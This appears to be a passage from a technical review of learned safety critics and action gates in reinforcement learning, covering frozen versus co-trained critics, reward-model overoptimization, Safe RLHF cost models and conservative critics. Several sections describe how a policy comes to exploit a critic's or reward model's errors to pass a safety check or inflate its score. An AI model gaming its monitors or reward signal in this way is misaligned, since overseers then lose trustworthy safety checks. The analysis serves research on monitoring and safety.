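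Even a steady AUC may be weak evidence of how well a gate chooses between actions in the same state. The figures above pool answers to different problems, so a critic gets credit for recognising which problems are hard. When the researchers compared only answers to the same problem, the critic's AUC averaged 0.84 rather than 0.96. They tested for a trend only in the pooled AUC.

To see what a drifting threshold does to a safety gate, suppose a gate blocks every action with a risk score above 0.52. The scores of safe and dangerous actions are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average for dangerous actions is always 0.5 higher. The AUC then stays at 0.96 even if all the scores shift by the same amount.

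| Best threshold for the current policy | Dangerous actions passed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52, as when the gate was set | 11% | 11% |
| 0.33, after all scores fall by 0.19 | 38% | 1% |
| 0.64, after all scores rise by 0.12 | 3% | 26% |

An engineer who monitored only the AUC would see no change in any of these cases, but the critic's calibration (the agreement between its scores and observed failure rates) has changed. Correcting it requires new labelled examples.

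### Written feedback that goes out of date

Some critics write advice instead of giving a score. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system called ECHO around such a critic. The policy, a language model, attempts a task, and a separate reward function scores the attempt. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the policy tries again with each one. Normally, the policy learns from the scores of its new attempts, and the critic learns from how much its advice improved them. In the frozen version, only the policy learns.

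The researchers tested policies with 4 and 7 billion parameters on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require searching (DeepSearch). The table gives scores out of 100. The version without a critic is ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Task | 4B, no critic | 4B, frozen | 4B, learning | 7B, no critic | 7B, frozen | 7B, learning |
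|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| SciWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |

Freezing the critic lowered the score in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. Zhicong Li and colleagues report 9.25 for the smaller model, which doesn't match the columns in their table. The drop was largest on SciWorld, where both policies did worse with a frozen critic than with none. They also name ALFWorld as one of the worst cases, but its drops are the smallest in the table.

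On WebShop, the smaller policy improved quickly with the frozen critic at first, then more slowly. The version with a learning critic overtook it. The researchers argue that a weak policy makes crude mistakes that general advice can fix, while a better policy fails for subtler reasons. To check this, they had another language model describe the causes of failed attempts from early, middle and late training, and found that the most common causes changed.

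However, the comparison may overstate the effect of staleness. The critic starts from the same base model as the policy, and the researchers don't describe training it before they froze it. If they didn't train it, it never learned to write useful advice for these tasks, and some of the gap would remain even if the policy's mistakes had stayed the same. The slowdown on WebShop is better evidence of staleness than the final scores, because a critic that was always bad at the task would have helped little early on.

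### Why some critics failed so much worse than others

The results differ partly because the critics affected learning in different ways. In ECHO, the policy's reward came from the task, so a policy that followed bad advice wasted attempts but was never rewarded for failing. Progress slowed or stopped short of what was possible, but no policy collapsed. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the critic's estimate was the entire objective, so gradient updates moved the model directly toward outputs the critic misjudged. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern with frozen reward models in Atari games, where predicted reward rose while true scores collapsed.

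Hongyang Li and colleagues provide the best evidence because they used the same frozen critic and the same starting policy in several ways. With the yes-or-no reward, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps, and accuracy ended close to that of a policy trained on checked answers. With the fully corrected score as the reward, accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of the policy trained on checked answers, but then fell to 16.2%. An earlier run with a different critic and policy used the raw score, which favoured short answers, as the reward. Answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy collapsed.

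A yes-or-no reward limits this kind of exploitation because an answer that has passed the threshold gains nothing from a higher score. It didn't eliminate the exploitation, since the share of false passes still grew. A gate also gives a yes or no, so the stable runs are the closest match to a robot whose critic only blocks actions. However, the language model was rewarded for any answer that passed, whereas a robot benefits from a false pass only if the action also earns task reward.

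The policies also changed by very different amounts during training. In the stable runs with the frozen critic as the only reward, the share of training problems solved rose only from about 52% to 53–54%, and average answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. A critic whose rankings hold up through such small changes may not remain reliable through large ones. ECHO's smaller policy scored only 6 on WebShop and 4.5 on SciWorld before training, so by the end it was behaving quite differently from the model its critic first gave feedback to.

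### How far a policy can move from a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this distance. They trained reward models to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a larger reward model in place of raters to provide the "true" reward. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model that stayed fixed. The true reward rose and then fell, while the score from the fixed model kept rising.

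They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely that answer has become than under the starting policy, and the KL divergence is the average. With d as its square root, the true reward followed two formulas:

Choosing the best of n answers: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

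The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. When the system chooses the best of n answers, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the policy gains 1.25 points by a distance of 2.5 and has lost them all by a distance of 5.

With larger reward models and more training comparisons, the true reward peaked higher and declined less afterwards. A penalty on the KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than choosing among answers did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method can't serve as a limit for the other.

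More data before freezing extends the useful distance only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. Doubling that distance means squaring the amount of data, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a million.

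Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well and sometimes slightly better, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model and left tests with policy training to future work.

A slow return on data would help explain why more pre-training didn't fix the frozen critic of Han and colleagues. To test how far that critic remained useful, they moved the starting model different distances in the direction it favoured, in a single step each time, and measured accuracy. On Game24, moving a quarter or half as far as a model moves in training when the critic is refitted raised accuracy by about 4 points, but moving the full distance brought no gain. On a related arithmetic task, the full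 distance still gained 3.9 points, so the useful range varied even between similar tasks.

These distances don't directly apply to a critic that only gates actions. The task reward determines how a gated policy changes, so the policy may change a lot without choosing actions the critic misjudges, or may start choosing them after a small change.

### A cost model for harmful answers

The closest counterpart to a safety critic in language-model training is the cost model in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of how helpful and how harmful each answer was, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements.

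The cost model C gives each answer a number that should be positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is harmless. For two answers to the same prompt, where workers ranked answer 1 as more harmful than answer 2, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ · C₁) − log σ(s₂ · C₂)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for an answer that workers labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first term trains the model to rank the two answers, and the other terms set the boundary between harmful and harmless at a cost of zero. A cost of 2, for example, corresponds to an 88% probability that the answer is harmful.

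The cost enters the policy's objective as a penalty, not as a gate, and the penalty's weight adjusts to keep the cost within a limit, as in the walking-robot study. Dai and colleagues first applied this limit to every answer, then relaxed it to an average because the strict version is hard to enforce. A policy can meet the average limit and still produce serious failures. If 90 answers have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero although a tenth of the answers are harmful.

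Each conversation is one prompt and one answer, so the cost model's target doesn't change with the policy. But the model can still score unfamiliar answers wrongly, and the policy can exploit the model's errors.

Dai and colleagues renewed the cost model over three rounds. In each round, the current language model wrote new answers, workers labelled them, and the researchers trained a reward model and a cost model before training the language model against both. Their stated reason for this was to find new prompts, not to keep the cost model from going stale. As training progressed, the language model could handle most of the original safety prompts, so from the second round on the researchers attacked it with their own prompts to expose remaining weaknesses. They needed the partly trained models for these attacks, so they couldn't collect all the data at the start.

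Workers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The main experiments include no run that kept the first cost model throughout, so they don't show how much of this improvement came from renewing it. The cost models told harmful from harmless answers with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. Each figure comes from a newly trained model, so the drop suggests that the later answers were harder to classify rather than that a model had gone stale. If so, a frozen first model might well have been less accurate on them too.

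Other researchers have trained the cost model only once. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a single round with a static cost model, and shows that the same model assigned lower costs to the language model's answers to hostile prompts afterward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a cost model on an existing dataset and uses that model to plot how harmful the resulting answers are. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains that the 2025 method replaces the limit on average cost with one that holds with high confidence. But if the cost model misjudges the new answers, meeting that limit with high confidence doesn't show that they are safe. Lower scores could mean that the answers became safer or that the language model learned to exploit the cost model's errors. Distinguishing the two requires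 an independent check, such as the workers' labels in Safe RLHF.

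## Does training the critic alongside the policy solve the problem?

Co-training updates the critic on fresh data while the policy learns, so it can correct errors that a frozen critic would keep. It prevented the collapse that Han and colleagues saw with a frozen critic in language-model training, though it improved results only slightly in Recovery RL. But a safety critic learns mainly from failures, and co-training provides few of them when a good gate keeps the policy from failing.

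### The co-training loop

Most versions repeat four steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action, the gate passes or replaces it, and the robot carries out the result.
2. The computer records the state, the action, the next state and whether the robot failed.
3. The learning algorithm updates the critic on a batch of records.
4. The algorithm updates the task policy, and the loop starts again with both new networks.

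The third step can correct an outdated target without any new failures. In the braking example, suppose the critic already correctly estimates that late swerves fail half the time. When the policy starts swerving after 60% of its approaches, the Bellman equation uses the new policy's next action. The estimate for approaching then rises from 1.98% to 30.4%, even if all the records are old.

The critic needs new failures to correct its errors on unfamiliar actions. Suppose a longer stride has a 20% chance of causing a fall, but the critic estimates 2% and the gate allows it. After 20 of these strides the robot has fallen about four times, which is enough to show that the estimate is far too low. If the stride caused a fall only once in 1,000 attempts, the robot would need thousands of attempts to reveal the risk. Simulated falls use only computing time, but a critic trained on them learns the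 simulator's physics, which may differ from the real robot's.

The critic's records must contain the action that the robot carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a critic trained on the policy's proposals would assign outcomes to actions that never happened. If the policy proposes a late swerve and the gate brakes instead, the critic would learn that the swerve was harmless. The task policy, however, may need a record of the proposal. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own attempts have to store it. A co-training loop may therefore have to record both actions.

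### A critic that overestimates risk on purpose

Even a critic that keeps learning is always slightly behind the policy, because it has no outcomes yet for the policy's newest actions. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with this delay by making the critic pessimistic about those actions and by limiting how far the policy moves at each update. Their critic minimizes

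loss = α · (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The last term is the usual Bellman error. The first part, scaled by the constant α, lowers the risk estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. If the policy still behaves as it did in the records, the two averages cancel.

If the network could set each estimate separately, the estimate with the lowest loss would be

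Q = target + α · (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability of the action under the current policy and β is its share of the records in that state. With α at 0.5, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, an action that the policy now takes 1.2 times as often as the records show would gain 10 percentage points of estimated risk. An action that the policy takes half as often would lose 25 points. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average about what the policy now does, but it can be too optimistic about actions the policy has largely given up.

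The gate draws up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none of them meets the threshold. Choosing the lowest estimate favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Making the critic uniformly pessimistic doesn't prevent this, because raising all the estimates by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

The threshold changes as training goes on:

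ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − V)

Here χ is the failure rate the engineer will accept per attempt, and V is the failure rate in the previous round. With γ at 0.99, a limit of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.02%. A neural network's estimates are unlikely to be that precise. If the previous failure rate was above the limit, the threshold is negative and no action can meet it, so the robot takes the lowest-risk action it has sampled.

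The policy's objective also includes a penalty on the critic's risk estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap each policy update's average KL divergence from the old policy at δ = 0.01. For normally distributed actions, this lets the average action shift by about 0.14 standard deviations. If the algorithm can't find a small enough step in 20 attempts, it skips the update.

### What the bound guarantees

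Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

ζ accounts for the error from estimating the old failure rate on a limited number of attempts. Δ is the critic's average overestimate, which tightens the bound. The last term accounts for policy drift, and its ε_C is the largest average change in risk, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action before the old policy takes over again.

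The drift term depends heavily on the discount. If ε_C is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the term is about 0.11 at γ = 0.7, so the policy's drift could add 11 percentage points to the failure rate. At γ = 0.99, the term is about 140. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound then gives no information unless the overestimate cancels this term. The difference comes from the factor (1 − γ)², which arises because a small change in behaviour can build up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each new state it leads to can affect the risk for about as many steps again.

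The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which puts them in the uninformative case. Reducing the drift term to 0.1 with the same γ would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than the one used.

In principle, a large enough overestimate cancels the drift. But the proof guarantees only that ε_C is at most 2, and at that value the average overestimate would have to exceed 28. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic's estimates at 1, so no setting of α can achieve this. Their theorem that total failures grow only with the square root of the amount of training also relies on the overestimate outweighing the drift.

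The proof also assumes that every executed action meets the threshold, but when no action does, the gate executes the lowest-risk one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training. Without this fallback, an overly pessimistic critic could reject every action and the program would never finish.

### Fewer failures in simulation

The method worked better than expected from its bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks: steering a point around traps, steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking with a four-legged robot. It reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or better rewards.

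Some failures occurred even when the failure-rate limit was set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate at first. The failure rate usually fell below the chosen limit after about 500 attempts. In the car task, adding 1,000 hand-labelled records to the starting data lowered the failure rate further.

None of the comparisons froze the critic. The closest competitor also kept training its critic, but used disagreement among 20 networks instead of deliberate overestimation, so co-training can't explain the improvement over it. Overestimation may not be the main reason either, because varying α from 0.05 to 5 barely changed performance. α may have mattered so little because small policy steps and fresh records would keep π/β close to 1.

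### A safer policy leaves fewer failures to learn from

As the policy improves, the critic's new data contain fewer violations. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recorded transitions are violations. If the transitions are independent, the estimated violation rate has a typical relative error of about 4%. If a safer policy produces only 10 violations in 10,000, the relative error is about 32%.

The absolute error falls from about 0.2 percentage points to 0.03, so the critic's estimate of the overall rate is accurate enough. But a gate has to detect particular dangers. If the violations are spread evenly over ten kinds of accident, the first dataset has 50 examples of each kind and the second has only one.

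Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, call this the safety paradox: a safer policy gives the critic worse data, and the worse critic then makes the policy less safe. Their critic estimates the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. They prove that an estimate from K recorded runs has an expected relative error of at most

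|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ

where μ is the average number of steps until the violation and σ is the standard deviation. Under further assumptions, they show that σ increases as the policy becomes safer. This result covers states from which the policy will eventually cause a violation, including those where it now takes longer to do so.

A random walk shows the effect. Suppose a robot is ten steps from a violation, and each move takes it one step closer with probability p or one step further away. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the average number of steps to the violation from 12.5 to 50, and the standard deviation from about 3 to about 35. At Yang and colleagues' discount of 0.97, the relative error of an estimate from 100 runs rises from about 0.8% to 6%. Their appendix analyses the same kind of walk but would overstate the variance tenfold in this case, because it multiplies the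 random time for one advance by ten instead of adding ten independent times.

The bound rises much faster, from about 2% to over 500%. Its second term doesn't shrink with more runs, although the actual error does. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect but provides little information about its size. With a simulator, collecting more data can offset the loss.

### A second policy that looks for violations

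To remedy this, Yang and colleagues train a second policy to cause violations. When the critic classifies more than 95% of recent states as safe, this policy collects half of the new data. It must stay fairly close to the main policy, so that its violations resemble mistakes the main policy might make. In a navigation task, for example, it drives towards the same goal but cuts through the hazards.

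The second policy's data would make the main policy look more dangerous than it is, so the algorithm gives each record a weight. If the main policy was half as likely as the second policy to take each of the three actions that led to a record, that record gets a weight of one eighth.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated tasks. With only the main policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks. Adding the second policy increased this share about tenfold in most of them. They also compared the critic's estimates with actual outcomes on 100,000 states in each of four tasks, and the errors were smaller with the second policy. The experiments with frozen robot critics lacked this kind of direct measurement.

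The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Violating steps per attempt, main policy only | Violating steps per attempt, with second policy | Reward, main policy only | Reward, with second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| SafetyHopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

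Results varied a lot between runs, and on PointPush the difference in violations was smaller than that variation. On PointGoal, an established method that adjusts a penalty for violations also reached 0.09, but its reward was only 14.7.

In these experiments, the learning algorithm uses the critic to determine where to increase reward and where to reduce risk. The critic doesn't gate actions, but the improvement in its accuracy should still be relevant to a gate, which needs the same kind of estimate.

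The method requires a second policy with its own critic, and it causes violations on purpose, so Yang and colleagues intend it for simulators, where violations do no damage. More violations aren't always better. When the second policy became active at 50% safe states, average violations over eight tasks were about seven times higher than with the 95% setting, possibly because the data no longer resembled the main policy's behaviour.

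### Forgetting rare dangers

A critic that keeps learning can also forget what it learned earlier. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in agents that learn the value of each action from a store of past experience. Once such an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains almost no examples of it, and the old examples either drop out of the store or become a tiny part of it. The network forgets the danger, and the policy returns to the actions that cause the catastrophe. Increasing the penalty for catastrophes doesn't prevent this once the examples are gone.

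Saunders and colleagues saw similar instability in an agent that learned *Pong* without a gate. After it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and 30%.

Lipton and colleagues added a separate network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program stores the preceding states in a permanent danger list. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, then subtracts the model's prediction, multiplied by a weight, from the agent's learning target. In two simple environments where an ordinary agent kept returning to catastrophes, the new agent learned to avoid them. It also earned more reward in the Atari games *Seaquest* and *Asteroids*, and lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*.

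The permanent list has a drawback for a gate. If only 1% of the states an agent meets are dangerous, training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states multiplies the estimated odds of danger by 99. A state with a true risk of 1% would then get an estimate of about 50%. A gate with a fixed threshold would need a correction for this. The error matters less for a penalty with an adjustable weight.

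The labels can also become outdated. A state enters the danger list because an earlier policy failed soon afterwards, and it stays there even if the current policy handles it well. Records of single transitions are less likely to become outdated. If a certain swerve on a certain road led to a skid, the record of it stays true whatever the policy does next, and the Bellman equation can combine it with the current policy's later actions.

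### Keeping old failures and running the fallback policy

FAITH, the October 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a large store of old transitions, including unsafe ones and those close to the safety border. Its critic is best-effort, so its target is the same for old and new data. The remaining risk is that the network forgets, which the stored transitions help prevent.

The program also lets the fallback policy control the robot in some attempts, so that the data include the actions the critic's training target relies on. Only the critic learns from these attempts, not the task policy. Nakamura and colleagues mixed data from two policies for a similar reason, but their task policy stayed fixed.

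Zhang and colleagues tested this step by replacing the fallback attempts with gated attempts by the task policy. In one simple simulation, a cart-like object speeds up or brakes on a line and earns more reward outside the permitted region than inside it. The share of safe attempts there fell from 100% to 83.9%, averaged over three runs. The standard deviation was 27.9 points, which would be consistent with two perfect runs and one in which only about half of the attempts were safe. In a driving task, the share fell from 100% to 97.7%.

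Zhang and colleagues also froze the gate from a finished training run and trained a new task policy through it. Of the attempts from states where safety was possible, 99.98% stayed safe in the line task and all did in the driving task. Rewards were only slightly lower than with the gate that kept learning. Leaving the permitted region earns more reward in the line task, so training favored exploiting any false passes, yet the new policy found almost none.

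This is good evidence that a gate can work for a new policy after co-training. But the state in the line task is only a position and a speed, so the data can cover it thoroughly. The new policy also learned the same task as the old one, and Zhang and colleagues reported the safest of three late versions from each run. Neither task shows whether a frozen gate would work with a new goal or a complicated robot.

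FAITH's full version also worked on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. While walking near protected areas, the robot stayed out of them in 99.95% of attempts and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a gate. Zhang and colleagues don't report freezing the gate on this robot.

### When too much caution stops learning

Overestimating risk protects against false passes but causes more false blocks. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative critics often raise their estimates over large regions, which blurs the difference between dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones. If the critic rates nearly every action as equally risky, its gradients provide no useful direction for updating the policy.

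Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, applies more pessimism where the critic is uncertain. From the network's gradients, it calculates a number u that is high when small changes in the training data would alter the critic a great deal. The weight on the pessimistic term is then

log(1 + u) · m

where m is 2 if the estimated cost is above the batch average and 1 otherwise. A well-covered, low-cost action with a u of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.01. An uncertain, costly one with a u of 10 gets about 4.8.

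This rule could keep overpenalizing poorly covered regions, so a second step tries to reduce the uncertainty. It moves the estimates for the most uncertain records towards a weighted average of the costs of nearby, better-known records. This helps if costs change gradually. But if a narrow hazard lies between two safe records, the average will be low and the critic may miss the hazard. Limiting the size of each update reduces the damage but doesn't supply the missing information.

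The published formulas raise two further doubts. Bethell and colleagues describe the pessimistic term as overestimating the cost of alternative actions, but minimizing it as printed would lower those estimates and raise the estimate for the recorded action. The sign may be a misprint. The second step appears to average the neighbours' immediate costs, while the critic is supposed to estimate the total future cost, so the critic could give a low estimate for a state just before a collision.

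Bethell and colleagues tested finished policies in ten runs per task. In the two tasks below, a simulated car had to press the right button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. The cost limit was 5 per attempt.

| Critic | Success, CarButton1 | Cost, CarButton1 | Success, CarButton2 | Cost, CarButton2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
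| Conservative | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

The car always succeeded only with the new critic, but its average cost was still about three times the limit. In CarButton1, that cost was also twice as high as with the conservative critic. The ordinary critic, which isn't designed to overestimate risk, produced the most cautious cars, so overestimation can't be the only cause of excessive caution.

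Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations, based on comparing costs during training with those of an agent that had no safety critic. In CarButton1, the average training cost was 9.5 without a critic, 6.0 with the new critic and 5.6 with the conservative one. The new critic's clearest improvement is in the shape of its estimates. In one navigation task, its gradient error was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one.

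### Learning only from actions the gate allows

A co-trained critic receives outcomes only for the actions that its own gate allows, so it tends to correct underestimates of risk but not overestimates. Suppose the gate's risk limit is 10% and the critic misjudges two strides. The first has a true risk of 15% but an estimated risk of 5%, so the gate allows it. After 200 uses the robot has fallen about 30 times, and the critic raises its estimate. The second has a true risk of 5% but an estimated risk of 15%, so the gate blocks it every time and the critic receives no outcomes for it. That overestimate remains unless the critic learns to lower it from similar actions that the gate allows.

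One way to get the missing outcomes is to let a few blocked actions through at random. If the gate passes 1% of 10,000 blocked proposals, the robot tries 100 of them. If 90% of the blocked proposals are dangerous, about 90 of those trials will fail, which is easily acceptable only in simulation. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) instead uses offline simulation and labels each proposal by whether the backup policy recovers after it.

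Learning from gated data may also make the critic worse at recognizing real dangers. If the gate stops every late swerve, new data contain no crashes from swerving. The critic may then forget the danger and start to pass late swerves again, as Lipton and colleagues saw with agents that had learned to avoid catastrophes. This would be worse if the policy had come to depend on the gate. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that such a policy may perform badly without its gate, and a gate gives no protection against a danger its critic has forgotten.

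In the closest test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fallback policy's attempts with gated ones. Safety fell, as one would expect if gated data are too narrow. But the change also removed examples of the fallback actions that the critic's target depends on, so the test can't separate the two causes.

Co-training also makes the critic less independent of the policy. A separate safety check is useful because it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the system it checks. When the policy and the critic learn from the same records, a faulty sensor or a wrongly labelled failure can cause errors in both, and the policy's actions determine which dangers appear in the critic's training data. The critic also changes with every update, so a test of one version doesn't validate the next.

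## How can a critic that stays frozen be kept safe to use?

Engineers who want to avoid retraining the critic can limit how far the policy moves, treat unfamiliar inputs as dangerous, adjust the threshold when errors appear, and check samples of what the gate lets through.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A critic is most reliable on behaviour like that in its training data, so keeping the policy close to that behaviour helps. Many learning algorithms cap the size of each update, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do with a KL limit of 0.01. But each cap limits only the change from the latest policy, so small updates can add up to a large change.

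Total variation is an easier measure of policy change to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions, and it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the KL divergence at some state is 0.01, the total variation there is at most √0.005, or about 0.071. Over 15 updates of this size, the limits add up to about 1.06. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the summed limit then doesn't restrict how different the policy could have become.

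A policy can move far from the original if its shifts all go in the same direction. For normally distributed actions, 15 shifts of 0.14 standard deviations, the most that the limit allows, add up to 2.1 standard deviations. Half of the new policy's actions then fall in a range that the original policy chose only 1.7% of the time.

Measuring each updated policy's distance from the policy that produced the critic's training data prevents this accumulation. But a limit on total variation is weak protection against rare errors. Suppose that in some state, the original policy proposed an unsafe action that the critic wrongly passes 0.1% of the time. With a total variation of 0.07, the new policy could propose that action 7.1% of the time. Keeping the increase below 0.1 percentage points would require a KL divergence of at most 0.000002.

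A cap on probability ratios suits rare errors better. If no action may become more than twice as likely as under the original policy, falsely passed actions that made up 0.1% of choices in a state can rise to at most 0.2%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose such a cap from the records of a policy already known to be safe. The method weights each record by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe one, to estimate the new policy's violation rate. It starts with a cautious cap and loosens it for as long as the estimate, corrected for limited data, stays within the user's risk tolerance. Picking the least restricted candidate policy that looks safe would instead favour policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

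Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate cap even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't be made.

Robots are harder because each action affects the states that follow, and the ratios multiply over a sequence of actions. A cap of 1.1 per action lets a particular sequence of 50 actions become up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. The cap can also prevent an improvement the engineer wants, such as the long strides in the earlier example, which became more than 3,000 times as likely.

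*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts the policy network's parameters instead. The method starts from a safe policy and a list of every state in which some action is unsafe. It then looks for the largest box of parameter values around the original ones in which every policy still prefers a safe action in all those states. After each update, it moves any parameter that has left the box back to the edge. Because the box stays fixed, the policy still prefers a safe action in those states after any number of updates.

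The proof requires the safe actions in a state to have a total probability above M/(1 + M), where M is the maximum number of safe actions. With three safe actions, for example, the total must be above 75%. At least one of them then has a probability above 25%, and every unsafe action has one below 25%, so the most likely action is safe.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which an agent crosses ice without falling into holes. The agent learned one layout and then a second with different holes. When the researchers put it back on the first layout, it made the following share of crossings safely, averaged over ten runs:

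| Training on the second layout | Safe attempts on the first layout | Success on the second layout |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee covers only the first layout. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, a correct list of unsafe actions, and an agent that always takes its most likely action, which a policy exploring at random doesn't do. It doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy good at the new task. Anisimov and colleagues suggest getting the list of unsafe actions from a gate. If that gate used a learned critic, any dangerous action the critic rated as safe would be missing from the list, and the box would preserve the mistake.

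### Treating unfamiliar inputs as dangerous

A policy can also change freely as long as it stays where the models behind the gate have enough data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy describe UNISafe, a gate that treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. UNISafe uses a world model and several additional networks, each of which predicts a range of possible values for the world model's next state. It measures uncertainty by how much these ranges differ, leaving out the randomness that every network expects.

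If u is this uncertainty and ε is the highest acceptable value, the margin h becomes

max{ h, κ · (u − ε) }

where κ is a positive constant. As before, a positive margin counts as failure. The best-effort critic then learns to avoid unfamiliar regions in the same way as obstacles. This is more useful than an alarm that sounds once the robot is already in an unfamiliar region, where its fallback policy may be unreliable too.

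Seo and colleagues set ε using recorded runs held out of training, so that the gate would rarely flag familiar behaviour. In a simulated driving task, the resulting critic recognised 95% of unsafe states, although its data contained no failures. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

They also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The task policy was fixed, and each gate faced 1,000 starting positions:

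| Gate | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures but intervened about five times as often as the ordinary gate. With a measure that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty, failures fell slightly further, to 18%, but the arm left 28% of attempts unfinished.

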